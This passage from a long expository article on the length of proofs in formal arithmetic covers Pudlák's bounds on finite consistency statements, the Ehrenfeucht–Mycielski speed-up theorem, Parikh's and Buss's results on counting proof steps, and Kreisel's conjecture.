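His theorem covers every sequential theory with finitely many axioms. A theory is sequential if it can code any finite list of the objects it is about, which even very weak theories of numbers or sets can do. The theorem also covers some theories with axiom schemes, including PA and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms for sets.

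Second-order arithmetic proves PA consistent by defining truth for the sentences of PA. T cannot do the same for itself, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of T defines truth for all the sentences of that language. But a proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, so a definition of truth for formulas of depth at most n is enough, and T has one for each n. The depth of a formula is the number of connectives and quantifiers nested inside one another.

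We can build these definitions in stages. Let Tr_0 define truth for formulas with no connectives or quantifiers, and let Tr_(d+1) extend Tr_d to formulas one level deeper. For example, "B and C" is true if B is true and C is true. Written out directly, this clause contains Tr_d twice, so the definition would at least double in length at every stage, and Tr_n would have more than 2^n symbols. To avoid this, we rewrite each stage so that Tr_d occurs only once. If b and c are the codes of B and C, then

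Tr_d(b) ∧ Tr_d(c)

is equivalent to

∀z ((z = b ∨ z = c) → Tr_d(z)).

Negations require a further device, due to Robert Solovay. One defines the relation between a formula and its truth value, where 0 means "true" and every other number means "false", instead of defining only when a formula is true. Saying that a formula is false then no longer requires a negation in front of Tr_d. With this device, the length of Tr_n is polynomial in n, and so is the length of T's proofs that Tr_n has the properties required of a truth definition.

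T can now prove Con_T(n) as follows.

1. T proves that every axiom of depth at most n is true according to Tr_n, and that the rules of inference preserve truth for formulas of this depth.
2. Let ψ(x) be the formula "in every proof with at most x symbols and depth at most n, all the formulas are true". From step 1, T proves ψ(0), and it proves that ψ(x) implies ψ(x + 1).
3. T derives ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on up to ψ(n), one at a time. (It may not have an induction axiom for ψ.)
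4. T proves that 0 = 1 is not true according to Tr_n. So no proof with at most n symbols contains it.

Step 3 has n stages, each of polynomial length, so the whole proof has polynomial length. The method does not prove Con(T), because it uses a different formula Tr_n for each n. To cover all n in one proof, T would need a single definition of truth for formulas of every depth, and Tarski's theorem rules this out.

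The restriction on the axioms may be necessary. Pudlák shows that, if one of his conjectures is true, every theory in a broad class has an extension with infinitely many axioms in which proofs of the extension's own finite consistency statements are longer than any polynomial in n.

### Bounds that nearly meet

The exponents ε and K can be far apart. In 1987 Pudlák almost closed the gap for a slightly different calculus, which includes Rosser's C-rule. This rule derives φ(c) from ∃x φ(x), where c is a new name. Mathematicians reason this way when they prove that an object of some kind exists and then say "let c be such an object". Later lines can use c without repeating the description φ. Pudlák says that the rule apparently shortens some proofs, but that he cannot prove this.

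The table gives the four bounds on ‖Con_T(n)‖_T.

| Bound | Logic | Conditions on T |
|---|---|---|
| more than n^ε, for some ε > 0 | ordinary | consistent, with some arithmetic and quickly recognizable axioms |
| at most n^K, for some K | ordinary | sequential with finitely many axioms, or certain schemes (including PA and ZF) |
| at least a constant times n/(log n)² | with the C-rule | consistent and sufficiently strong, with quickly recognizable axioms |
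| at most a constant times n | with the C-rule | sequential with finitely many axioms |

The proof of the linear upper bound improves the argument from truth in three ways. First, a more careful count shows that setting up a definition of truth for depth d takes only about d² symbols. Second, an n-symbol proof of a contradiction can be rearranged so that its formulas have depth at most about √n, so d² is at most about n. Third, a shortcut replaces the n separate stages from ψ(0) to ψ(n).

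For n = 10^100, (log₂ n)² is about 110,000, so the shortest proof of Con_T(n) has between 10^95 and 10^100 symbols, ignoring constant factors. A theory that meets these conditions can therefore rule out a contradiction in itself only up to about the length of the proof it uses, or somewhat beyond. Pudlák adds that a consistency proof is useless if it comes from a theory whose own consistency is in doubt. The sceptic would need a proof in a weaker theory that she already trusts, and it is an open question whether such a theory has short proofs of these statements about a stronger one. Buss notes that it is also open whether a lower bound like n^ε holds when both the contradictions and the proofs are measured in steps.

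### Replacing n by a fast-growing function

To get a larger speed-up, Pudlák considers the sentences Con_T(f(n)) for a fast-growing function f. The language of T usually has no symbol for f, so Con_T(f(n)) abbreviates "there is a y such that y = f(n) and Con_T(y)", where a formula with two variables expresses that y = f(x). The function must be increasing and meet two further conditions:

- T proves that f is total, meaning that for every x there is exactly one y with y = f(x).
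- The values of f are easy to check. Whenever m = f(n), T proves this in a number of symbols that is polynomial in the number of digits of n and m.

Let T be a sufficiently strong theory to which the lower bound applies. Then there are constants δ > 0 and c such that, for large n,

‖Con_T(f(n))‖_T ≥ f(n)^δ and ‖Con_T(f(n))‖_(T + Con(T)) ≤ c log n.

The short proof in T + Con(T) derives "for all x, Con_T(f(x))" from "for all x, Con_T(x)" and the fact that f is total. This derivation has a fixed length, and substituting n for x adds about log n symbols.

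For the lower bound, let m = f(n). The sentences Con_T(f(n)) and Con_T(m) are about the same number, but the first describes it through f and n, while the second gives its binary digits. The known lower bound applies to the second. To pass from the first sentence to the second, T proves that f(n) = m and that f has only one value at n. The two conditions on f make this cheap, so for some fixed j and large n,

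m^ε < ‖Con_T(m)‖_T ≤ ‖Con_T(f(n))‖_T + (log m)^j.

When m is large, (log m)^j is tiny compared with m^ε, so Con_T(f(n)) must have almost the same lower bound, and any δ below ε works.

Requiring that values be easy to check excludes little. Given a program for any computable function f, let s be the number of steps the program takes on input n, and let g(n) = 2^s. A program cannot print more than s binary digits in s steps, so g(n) is at least f(n). To check a proposed value of g(n), we run the program and count its steps, which takes about as long as reading the binary digits of 2^s.

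The requirement that T prove f total excludes some functions, since no such theory can prove every computable function total. The theorem therefore shows only that no function that T proves total can bound the speed-up, whereas Fuchino's theorem applies to every computable function. The advantage of Pudlák's theorem is that its sentences are explicit and state simply that T has no contradiction below a certain length.

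### An example with towers of twos

Let T be PA, and let tower(n) be the value of a tower of n twos, so tower(1) = 2, tower(2) = 4, tower(3) = 16 and tower(4) = 65,536. PA proves that this function is total. Its values are easy to check, because tower(n) in binary is a 1 followed by tower(n − 1) zeros. A program can count the zeros and then check that count in the same way.

The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so the following figures depend on assumptions. Suppose that δ is 1/4 and that the lower bound already holds for the values of n in the table. Suppose also that the fixed part of the short proof takes a million symbols and that each binary digit of n adds a thousand.

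| n | Symbols needed in PA | Symbols sufficient in PA + Con(PA) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | at least 16 | 1,003,000 |
| 5 | at least 10^4,932 | 1,003,000 |
| 6 | at least 2^(2^65,534) | 1,003,000 |
| 1,000 | more than tower(999) | 1,010,000 |

At n = 4 the lower bound is trivial, and PA may well have the shorter proof. At n = 5 no proof in PA would fit into the observable universe. The terms omitted from the lower bound don't change this. With j = 10, for example, (log m)^j is about 10^48, which is negligible beside 10^4,932.

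A much smaller δ would delay the speed-up by only one row. If δ were 1/1,000, the bound at n = 5 would fall to about 5 × 10^19, and the omitted terms could cancel it, but at n = 6 the bound would still exceed 2^(2^65,526). Friedman calls the situation with "hard numbers" for realistic formal systems "rather unclear" and considers it an important topic for future research.

### A short proof that a long proof exists

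PA has no short proof of Con_PA(tower(6)), but it has a short proof that PA proves this sentence. In general, Pudlák shows that, for the same theories T and functions f, T proves Pr_T(Con_T(f(n))) in at most a constant times log n symbols. The argument, which T can formalize, goes as follows.

1. Let y be any number. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including Con_T(y).
2. If T is consistent, it proves Con_T(y) by checking all the strings with at most y symbols.
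3. So for every y, T proves Con_T(y).
4. T also proves that f is total and can calculate its values. So for every x, T proves Con_T(f(x)).

The formal version of this argument has a fixed length, and substituting n for x adds about log n symbols. Under assumptions like those in the table, PA proves in about a million symbols that Con_PA(tower(6)) has a proof, although any such proof has at least 2^(2^65,534) symbols. Parikh's sentences have the same property, but they are constructed to refer to their own proofs.

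By step 3, PA proves "for every y, PA proves Con_PA(y)", yet it does not prove "for every y, Con_PA(y)".

The short proof can also describe a particular long proof. In *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, Pudlák (2020) notes that for sequential theories with finitely many axioms, a program can construct a proof of Con_T(n) in time polynomial in n. A weak theory of arithmetic proves, for all n at once, that the program's output is a proof of Con_T(n) in T.

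Someone who trusts PA can therefore accept Con_PA(tower(6)) without seeing a proof of it. Someone who doubts that PA is consistent gains nothing from the short proof, which would exist even if PA were inconsistent, because step 1 covers that case.

As with G, the short proof does not give T a short proof of Con_T(f(n)) itself, because T's shortest proof of the required instance of reflection has nearly f(n)^δ symbols. T + Con(T) proves Con_T(f(n)) directly, so it does not need to go through Pr_T.

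The same effect occurs with sentences that are not about proofs. Pudlák reports a 1993 result, obtained with Petr Hájek and Franco Montagna, about a weak theory of arithmetic with restricted induction, which cannot prove that 2^x exists for every x. For each n, this theory proves that the number tower(2^n) exists, but the proof takes at least about 2^n symbols. Its proof that this existence statement is provable needs a number of symbols polynomial in n, so the speed-up is only exponential.

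## Why any new axiom shortens some proofs beyond every computable bound

Any sentence that T does not already prove shortens some proofs when it is added as an axiom. The sentence does not have to be about proofs, as Con(T) is, and it can even be false. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved this in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* (1971), using undecidability instead of sentences about the length of proofs.

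A theory is decidable if a program can determine, for every sentence, whether the theory proves it. The theorem concerns a theory T and a sentence α in its language.

*If T + ¬α is undecidable, there is no computable function f such that ‖φ‖_T ≤ f(‖φ‖_(T + α)) for every sentence φ that T proves.*

### The proof

Pudlak gives the proof in a few lines. It shows that a computable bound would let a program decide T + ¬α.

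1. Suppose T + ¬α proves φ. Then T proves "if ¬α, then φ", which is equivalent to α ∨ φ ("α or φ"). Conversely, if T proves α ∨ φ, then T + ¬α proves φ, because it rules out α. So T + ¬α proves φ exactly when T proves α ∨ φ.
2. T + α has a short proof of α ∨ φ, whatever φ is. The first line is the axiom α, the second is the logical axiom α → (α ∨ φ), and the third is α ∨ φ, by modus ponens. With brackets left out of the count, these lines have 4|α| + 2|φ| + 3 symbols.
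3. Suppose that f is a computable bound. We can assume that f never decreases, since otherwise we could replace f(l) by the largest of f(0), …, f(l). Then, if T proves α ∨ φ at all, it has a proof with at most f(4|α| + 2|φ| + 3) symbols.
4. A program can now decide whether T + ¬α proves φ. It calculates L = f(4|α| + 2|φ| + 3) and checks every string of at most L symbols. If one of them is a proof of α ∨ φ in T, the program answers "yes". Otherwise it answers "no".
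5. By steps 1 and 3, both answers are always correct. So T + ¬α is decidable, contrary to the assumption.

For each computable f, infinitely many theorems of T break the bound. If only finitely many did, adding a large enough constant to f would give a bound that holds for all of them.

### Running the search on one sentence

The search in step 4 is a perfectly good program for any computable f, whether or not f is a bound. To see how it fails, let T be PA, let α be Con(PA), and let f(l) = 2^l. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence N that amounts to this:

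*The search answers "no" when given this sentence.*

Suppose Con(PA) has 10,000 symbols when written out and N has 30,000. Then PA + Con(PA) proves Con(PA) ∨ N in 100,003 symbols. Given N, the program calculates L = 2^100,003, which is about 10^30,104, and looks for a proof of Con(PA) ∨ N among all strings of at most that length. The search is far too long to run in practice, but it is finite, so it either finds a proof or shows that there is none of length L or less.

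If the answer is "yes", PA proves Con(PA) ∨ N. PA can also verify the search, so it proves that the answer is "yes" and therefore that N is false. PA then proves Con(PA), which is impossible by the second incompleteness theorem if PA is consistent.

So the answer is "no". PA can retrace this search too, so it proves N and hence Con(PA) ∨ N. The program missed the proof of this disjunction because it searched only up to 2^100,003 symbols. The shortest proof in PA is longer than that, while 100,003 symbols are enough in PA + Con(PA), so 2^l is not a bound.

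N closely resembles G, the sentence about a googolplex, and is equivalent to the statement that Con(PA) ∨ N has no proof in PA with 2^100,003 symbols or fewer. The general proof assumes that T + ¬α is undecidable, so it does not need to construct such a sentence.

### Every proper extension

The argument used only the facts that PA does not prove Con(PA) and that a program can calculate 2^l. It also needed much less than PA. Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction, is enough to verify any particular calculation, so no program decides any consistent theory that contains it.

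Pudlak draws the general corollary. Let T be any theory containing Robinson arithmetic, and let U be a proper extension of T, meaning that U proves everything T proves and more. Choose a sentence α that U proves and T does not. Then T + ¬α is consistent, since otherwise T would prove α. It also contains Robinson arithmetic, so it is undecidable and the theorem applies. If α is not an axiom of U, proving it adds only a fixed number of symbols to each of the short proofs. So no computable function bounds the speed-up of U over T.

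Each Z_{i+1} proves arithmetical sentences that Z_i does not, so this is another proof of Gödel's 1936 claim for proof length measured in symbols. Unlike Fuchino's proof, it does not require the stronger theory to prove the consistency of the weaker one.

The new axiom can be false. If PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬Con(PA), so adding ¬Con(PA) as an axiom also shortens some proofs beyond any computable bound. The theorems with shortened proofs are still true, because PA proves them. But a short proof from a false axiom is no reason to believe its conclusion, since the same three lines prove ¬Con(PA) ∨ φ for every φ, even when φ is 0 = 1 and the disjunction is false.

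In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) proved the theorem in the proof checker Lean for every theory containing IΣ1, which is PA with induction restricted to Σ1 formulas. They measure a proof by its code number instead of its number of symbols. For example, with f(x) = 2^(x+1), they obtain a theorem whose smallest proof code in the stronger theory is less than the logarithm of its smallest proof code in the weaker one. In their coding, a proof with n characters has a code number of roughly 2^n, so if the shorter proof has l characters, the longer one has more than about 2^l.

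### When the speed-up has a computable bound

The condition that T + ¬α is undecidable cannot be dropped. Suppose a program decides T + ¬α. We can then list the theorems that T + α proves in at most n symbols and keep those that T + ¬α also proves. These theorems follow from T with either α or ¬α added, so they follow from T alone. We can therefore search T until we find a proof of each one, and the length of the longest proof found is a computable bound on how many symbols T needs to prove any of them.

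For example, pure first-order logic in the language of arithmetic, with no arithmetical axioms, is undecidable, as Saitou and Noguchi also verified in Lean. Let α be the sentence "there are at least two objects". Under ¬α the universe has a single object, so the symbols of arithmetic have only finitely many possible interpretations, and a program can check them all. Logic + ¬α is therefore decidable, so adding α to pure logic shortens proofs only by a computable amount.

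The bound depends on sorting the theorems of T + α into those that T already proves and those that need α. Carl (2014), in *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms*, deduced from Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem that no program can do this sorting if T + ¬α is undecidable. With such a program, the procedure just described would produce a computable bound, which their theorem rules out.

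Carl applies this to set theory, assuming that the theories involved are consistent. ZFC is ZF plus the axiom of choice, which says that one element can be chosen from every set in any collection of non-empty sets at once. No program can take a theorem of ZFC and determine whether ZF alone proves it. A program also cannot determine, for each theorem of PA, how complex the formulas in the induction axioms used to prove it have to be. A mathematician who has a short proof from a new axiom therefore has no general method for finding out whether the axiom was necessary.

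Solomon (1978), in *Some results on measure independent Gödel speed-ups*, showed that a stronger theory shortens some of a weaker theory's proofs beyond every computable bound, whatever the measure of length, exactly when no program can list the sentences that the stronger theory proves and the weaker one leaves undecided. A conservative extension adds no such sentences in the old vocabulary, so it can shorten proofs of the old theorems only by a computable amount.

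### Long proofs within a single theory

Suppose T is consistent, and let α be 0 = 1. Then T + α is an inconsistent proper extension of T. It proves every sentence φ in at most 3|φ| + c symbols, for some constant c, by deriving φ from the contradiction between 0 = 1 and its negation. The corollary therefore implies that, for every computable f, some theorem φ of T has no proof in T of at most f(|φ|) symbols.

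In PA and set theory, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. Joel Spencer called this a folk theorem, "surely known in the 1930's", in a 1983 note that Peccatte (1998) reproduced in a mailing list post, *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*. Spencer argued that if every theorem with n symbols had a proof with at most f(n) symbols, for some computable f, a program could test whether any sentence is a theorem by checking all strings up to that length. No program can do this for PA or set theory.

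For f(n) = 10^100 · 2^(2^n), this gives a theorem with n symbols whose shortest proof has length at least f(n). Spencer summarized the result as "There exist short theorems with long proofs", but warned that the summary is somewhat misleading. The argument does not limit n, so the theorem may itself be very long and have a much longer proof.

Some function does bound the length of the shortest proofs, though no computable one does. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (2014) considers a program that searches for a proof of φ and halts when it finds one. This program has |φ| + c symbols, for some constant c, and runs for at least as many steps as the proof has symbols. So the shortest proof of φ has at most B(|φ| + c) symbols, where B is again the longest running time of a halting program of the given size. If we knew B(|φ| + c), we could search every proof up to that length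 and, if none proved φ, conclude that φ has no proof.

In *Long and short proofs*, Calude and Staiger (2022) sharpen Spencer's theorem. For any computable f, let I be the set of theorems φ whose shortest proof has at least f(|φ|) symbols. They show that no program can decide whether a given sentence is in I. A program can decide whether a sentence φ has a proof of fewer than f(|φ|) symbols by checking every candidate. If it could also decide whether φ is in I, it could decide whether φ is a theorem.

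A theorem can have a long proof without being hard in any other sense. Calude and Staiger describe a result about "trivially true" theorems from Hartmanis's *On effective speed-up and long proofs of trivial theorems in formal theories* (1976). For any computable function f, there is an infinite set of theorems that some program can recognize, yet each theorem's proof is longer than f(m), where m is the amount of memory the program uses on that theorem. For example, a program can recognize Fuchino's sentences φ(**n**) by their form, even though we can choose them so that their proofs in T are as long as we like.

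None of this applies to decidable theories such as Presburger arithmetic, the first-order theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) proves a triple exponential bound on the length of the shortest proofs of Presburger arithmetic's theorems from one set of axioms. The same bound limits how much a more efficient set of axioms can shorten those proofs.

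### Disjunctions and theorems of interest

The theorem covers so many axioms partly because its proof uses artificial sentences. In T + α, the proof of α ∨ φ uses nothing about φ, and the disjunction is weaker than α. In T, a proof has to show that φ follows from ¬α, which may take a lot of work. Adding α makes that work unnecessary without giving an easier way to prove φ.

The proof also gives no example of a theorem that a mathematician would want to prove. The sentences Con_T(f(n)) are more explicit, but they are about proofs in T, and their short proofs need Con(T), not just any new axiom.

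We can ask whether speed-up occurs on a particular set A of theorems of T, such as those in some branch of mathematics. Royer (1989) showed in *Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups* that the speed-up on A exceeds every computable bound exactly when no program can list a set of sentences that contains no member of A but contains every sentence provable in the stronger theory and not in T.

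This rules out any set of theorems that a program can recognize. If A is such a set, a program can list all the sentences outside A, which include everything that T fails to prove. The search that gives a bound when T + ¬α is decidable works here too, because a program can pick out the members of A from the theorems it lists. So for any fixed f, the speed-up on the sentences Con_T(f(n)) has a computable bound, though it may grow much faster than f. To exceed every computable bound, we need either a different family of sentences for each bound or a set of theorems that no program can recognize.

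Experiments with automatic theorem provers also give little reason to expect large savings on typical theorems. *Rare Speed-up in Automatic Theorem Proving Reveals Tradeoff Between Computational Time and Information Value* (2015) reports tests in which the new axioms were theorems of the original system. Proofs seldom became shorter and more often became longer. Adding an axiom cannot lengthen the shortest proof, so the increase reflects how the provers search. These tests do not contradict Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem, because it concerns shortest proofs and axioms that the original theory does not prove.

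An axiom can shorten proofs even if it has few interesting consequences. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) studies axioms stating that randomly chosen strings are incompressible, meaning roughly that no program much shorter than the string can print it. Adding such axioms does not help prove interesting new theorems, but it may make proofs much shorter, unless NP equals PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

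The theorem allows for larger reductions in proof length in ordinary mathematics but does not guarantee any. In a message quoted in Friedman (1998), *length of proofs*, the logician Martin Davis hoped that large cardinals would give "short neat proofs" where only unwieldy ones were available. Large cardinals are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. By the corollary, axioms asserting their existence shorten some proofs enormously, but it does not establish whether mathematicians want any of those proofs.

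Pudlak finds the corollary "rather disturbing" for a different reason. One aim of research on proof length is to explain why certain problems are hard to solve. His example is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time cannot be solved in polynomial time. Suppose someone showed that every proof of P ≠ NP in ZF is too long to write down. This might not explain why nobody had found a proof, because mathematicians who accept ZF would generally accept Con(ZF) too, and P ≠ NP might have a short proof in ZF + Con(ZF).

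The theorem does not show that Con(ZF) would shorten a proof of P ≠ NP, or even that ZF proves P ≠ NP. But a lower bound on proof length in one theory cannot rule out a short proof from other axioms that mathematicians would accept. Pudlak therefore suggests that researchers also study weak theories, rather than only seeking lower bounds in the strongest possible ones, and find out which theories are adequate for which problems.

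## Counting steps instead of symbols: the proofs of Parikh, Krajíček and Buss

PA's long proof of G and the program in Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's proof both go through every string up to some length, which works only because proof length is measured in symbols. Gödel's own claim is about steps, so it needs a different proof. Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, relays the logician Georg Kreisel's report that Gödel had meant symbols, but Buss follows the definition in the note and counts steps.

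Lower bounds on the number of symbols do not prove Gödel's claim about the number of steps. A theorem that needs a googol symbols might still need only a few steps, as **n** = **n** does when n is large. To prove the claim, one has to find theorems of Z_i that need many steps no matter how long the formulas in those steps are.

### Parikh's theorem

Parikh solved this problem in 1973 for the schematic version of PA in which S is the only function symbol and addition and multiplication are relations. Buss calls this version PA*. Parikh proved the following theorem.

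*If there is a number k such that PA\* proves φ(**n**) in at most k steps for every n, then PA\* proves "for all x, φ(x)".*

A theory may prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself, as PA does with the sentences Con_PA(n). By Parikh's theorem, this can happen in PA* only if the number of steps needed to prove the instances is unbounded. The converse is immediate, because a proof of "for all x, φ(x)" yields each φ(**n**) in a fixed number of further steps.

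Parikh sorted the infinitely many proofs of at most k steps into finitely many patterns, which he called proof analyses. An analysis records which scheme or rule justifies each line and which earlier lines the rule uses, but not the formulas themselves. For example, the three-step proof of **n** = **n** has the same analysis for every n.

Filling in the blanks means solving equations between formulas, which logicians call unification. For example, if line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens, then line 2 must be the formula "line 1 → line 3". Parikh's method solves these equations in two stages.

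The first stage finds the connectives, quantifiers and relation symbols. A standard algorithm either produces the simplest solution or shows that there is none. The second stage finds the terms. Every term in PA* is a row of S's followed by 0 or a variable. There are only finitely many essentially different ways to choose the last symbols, and once we have chosen them, only the number of S's in each term remains unknown. Substituting a term with b S's for x in a term with a S's gives a term with a + b S's, so the conditions on the terms become equations such as c = a + b, a = b and a = b + 2.

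These equations involve addition but not multiplication, so Presburger arithmetic can express them. Therefore, for each formula φ(x) and each k, Presburger arithmetic has a formula B(x) such that B(n) is true exactly when PA* proves φ(**n**) in at most k steps. Presburger arithmetic is decidable, so a program can determine whether φ(**n**) has such a proof, even though there are infinitely many candidate proofs.

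The theorem follows in four steps.

1. Suppose that φ(**n**) has a proof with at most k steps for every n. Then B(n) is true for every n. Presburger arithmetic proves or refutes every sentence in its language, so it proves "for all x, B(x)", and PA* does too.
2. PA* can formalize the connection between B(x) and proofs. It therefore proves that, for every x, φ(**x**) has a proof in PA* with at most k steps.
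3. The first stage of the unification limits the depth of the formulas that these proofs need, and the limit is the same for every x.
4. PA* can define truth for formulas of limited depth and show that a proof containing only such formulas has a true conclusion. So PA* proves "for all x, φ(x)".

Step 4 uses a restricted form of reflection. PA* can prove that any statement with a PA* proof whose formulas stay below a fixed depth is true, but it cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

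Parikh's method also describes which instances of a formula can have short proofs. For any φ(x) and k, the numbers n for which PA* proves φ(**n**) in at most k steps form a finite set together with finitely many arithmetic progressions. Let φ(x) be "x is prime". Every infinite arithmetic progression contains numbers that are not prime, and a consistent PA* does not prove that they are prime. So for each k, only finitely many primes can be proved prime in at most k steps. The same holds for proofs that a number is a square, since the gaps between squares keep growing.

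### Speed-up from one order to the next

Parikh's theorem gives unbounded speed-up of second-order arithmetic over PA*. Second-order arithmetic proves "for all x, Con_PA*(x)", and so proves each Con_PA*(**n**) in some fixed number of steps. PA* also proves each of these sentences. If some fixed number of steps were enough for all of them in PA*, then by Parikh's theorem PA* would prove "for all x, Con_PA*(x)", which is equivalent to the consistency of PA*.

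This argument shows that the number of steps needed in PA* has no upper limit, but it does not say how fast the number grows. Krajíček obtained a rate by bounding the number of symbols in terms of the number of steps. He calls a schematic system simple if it has at most one function symbol, and that symbol takes a single argument. For every simple system there is a constant c such that:

*If B has a proof with k steps, it also has a proof with k steps and at most 2^(2^(c(k + |B|))) symbols.*

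Like Parikh, Krajíček deals with the formulas first and then the terms. A proof with k steps applies schemes and rules only k times, and each application depends only on the top few layers of the formulas involved. We can therefore replace parts that lie far enough below with a simple formula, such as y = y, as long as equal parts remain equal and the conclusion B stays the same. Krajíček uses this to show that the depth of the formulas need not exceed ck plus the depth of B, for some constant c. This bound holds in every schematic system, whatever function symbols it has.

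For the terms, Krajíček again counts S's, which gives a system of linear equations with roughly 2^(ck) unknowns when B is fixed. A theorem from combinatorial optimization bounds the smallest solution in natural numbers. The two exponentials arise because this bound is exponential in the size of the system, which is itself exponential in k.

Krajíček then applies this result to the sentences Con_T(f(n)), for which Pudlák had already proved a lower bound on the number of symbols in a proof. We turn a lower bound on symbols into one on steps by taking logarithms twice, dividing by c and subtracting the length of the sentence. The following table starts from the earlier figures for f(n) = tower(n), which assumed an exponent of 1/4.

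| n | Symbols needed for Con_T(tower(n)) | Base-2 logarithm taken twice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | at least 2^16,384 | 14 |
| 6 | at least 2^(2^65,534) | 65,534 |
| 1,000 | more than tower(999) | more than tower(997) |

The bound on steps is uninformative for n = 5, because the length of the sentence is far more than 14. For large n, losing two exponentials makes little difference.

Higher-order variables take no arguments, so they add no new terms, and the method works for arithmetic of every order. Krajíček concludes that for each order there is a number k such that, for every m, some theorem of arithmetic of that order has a proof with k steps in the next order but needs at least m steps in its own. Like Parikh's extension to all orders, his proof requires a language in which addition and multiplication are relations.

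### Why function symbols break the argument

In the usual language of PA, x + y and x · y are terms, and terms can contain other terms. An expression such as (x + S(0)) · (y + x) forms a branching tree, so a single number no longer describes it. If we substitute a term for x, a copy of that term appears wherever x occurs. The equations in the second stage of the unification then relate trees instead of sums of numbers, and Presburger arithmetic cannot express them.

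No other general method can replace it. Buss lists the main results. Warren Goldfarb proved that no program can solve all equations of this kind when the language has arbitrary function symbols. William Farmer showed that a program can solve them when every function symbol takes a single argument. V. P. Orevkov, and also Krajíček and Pudlák, proved that no program can determine in general whether a given proof analysis fits some proof of a given formula.

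This does not imply that no program can tell whether a formula has a proof with at most k steps, because a formula may fit several analyses, some easier to solve than others. Buss proved that this question is undecidable for one version of the sequent calculus, a system in which each line of a proof is a pair of lists of formulas. In his survey of Parikh's work, he says it is open whether the same is true of every schematic version of PA or of first-order logic with a function symbol that takes two arguments.

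### Kreisel's conjecture

Kreisel conjectured that Parikh's theorem holds for PA in its usual language:

*If there is a number k such that PA proves φ(**n**) in at most k steps for every n, then PA proves "for all x, φ(x)".*

As Cavagnetto explains, a short proof of φ(**n**) for a large n cannot use all the information in the numeral, so it should work for other numbers too. If the conjecture is true, the argument from Con_PA(**n**) immediately gives unbounded speed-up for the usual language.

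Hrubeš (2008), in *Kreisel's Conjecture with minimality principle*, points out that this intuition is wrong in general. PA can verify the sum of any two numbers in a fixed number of steps, although the result depends on the exact numbers. S^m(x) stands for x preceded by m S's, so the numeral **m** is S^m(0). Let ψ(x) be the formula x + **m** = S^m(x).

1. PA proves "for all y, 0 + y = y", which gives ψ(0).
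2. PA also proves "for all x and y, S(x) + y = S(x + y)". So if ψ(x) holds, then S(x) + **m** = S(x + **m**) = S(S^m(x)).
3. The term S(S^m(x)) consists of m + 1 S's followed by x, and so does S^m(S(x)). They are the same string. So ψ(S(x)) holds.
4. By one induction axiom, ψ(x) holds for every x. Substituting **n** for x gives **n** + **m** = S^m(**n**), and S^m(**n**) is the numeral for n + m.

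The proof has the same number of steps however large n and m are, because the addition takes place inside the terms and is not counted as steps. So for every even number, PA can prove in a fixed number of steps that the number is even, by showing that **m** + **m** equals the numeral for 2m. These proofs do not extend to odd numbers, so a short proof for a large number does not always work for its neighbours.

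The evenness example does not refute Kreisel's conjecture, which assumes short proofs for every n. Fixed-length proofs of products would refute it, because of a theorem by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich. Suppose that a calculation can confirm whenever a number n has some property. By their theorem, there are two polynomials p and q such that n has the property exactly when the equation

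p(n, y_1, …, y_r) = q(n, y_1, …, y_r)

has a solution in the natural numbers. The polynomials depend on the property but not on n. To prove that n has the property, one can substitute a solution and work out both sides, which takes the same number of additions and multiplications for every n. If PA could verify each product in a fixed number of steps, as it can each sum, the whole proof would also have a fixed number of steps.

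Now let φ(x) be "x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". A calculation can confirm each φ(**n**), so each would have a proof with a fixed number of steps. But "for all x, φ(x)" is Con(PA), which PA does not prove.

The answer to Kreisel's question depends on details of the axioms that don't affect which theorems PA proves. Most of the results in the table come from Hrubeš's article and the work it cites. The identity scheme has an axiom x = y → t(x) = t(y) for every term t.

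| Axioms | Function symbols | Kreisel's conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| induction scheme and identity scheme | S | true |
| induction scheme and identity scheme | S, + | true |
| induction scheme and identity scheme | S, +, · | open |
| induction scheme and identity scheme | S, +, ·, − | false |
| least number principle and finitely many identity axioms | S, +, · and any finite number of others | true |

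The last row is Hrubeš's own theorem. The least number principle states that if any number satisfies A, there is a smallest number that does. Replacing the induction scheme with this principle leaves the theorems of PA unchanged, but it can change the number of steps they need. In the version of PA with the least number principle, if infinitely many instances φ(**n**) have proofs of at most k steps, PA proves φ(x) for all x above some number. This version therefore cannot prove each even number to be even, or derive all the induction axioms, within a fixed number of steps. Hrubeš concedes that his theorem implies little about the version with the induction scheme.

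Changing the logic can also make the conjecture true. *The Kreisel length-of-proof problem* proves it for the usual schematic versions of PA when the logic has no scheme ∀x P(x) → P(t). Without this scheme, proofs must build up either the formula or the term t in separate steps, so introducing a large term takes many steps.

*k-Provability in PA* (Santos and Kahle, 2021) and *On Notions of Provability* (Santos, 2023) both describe the conjecture as open for the usual logic with the induction scheme and with symbols for addition and multiplication.

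### Buss's theorem

In 1994 Buss proved Gödel's claim for the usual language without settling Kreisel's conjecture. He showed that the speed-up is unbounded at every order. For each i, there is a fixed number k and an infinite list of Π1 theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … of Z_i such that every theorem on the list can be proved in at most k steps in Z_{i+1}, but no fixed number of steps is enough to prove them all in Z_i.

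The theorem also holds when the language has a symbol for every primitive recursive function. These functions include a form of subtraction, so the theorem covers versions of PA for which Kreisel's conjecture is false.

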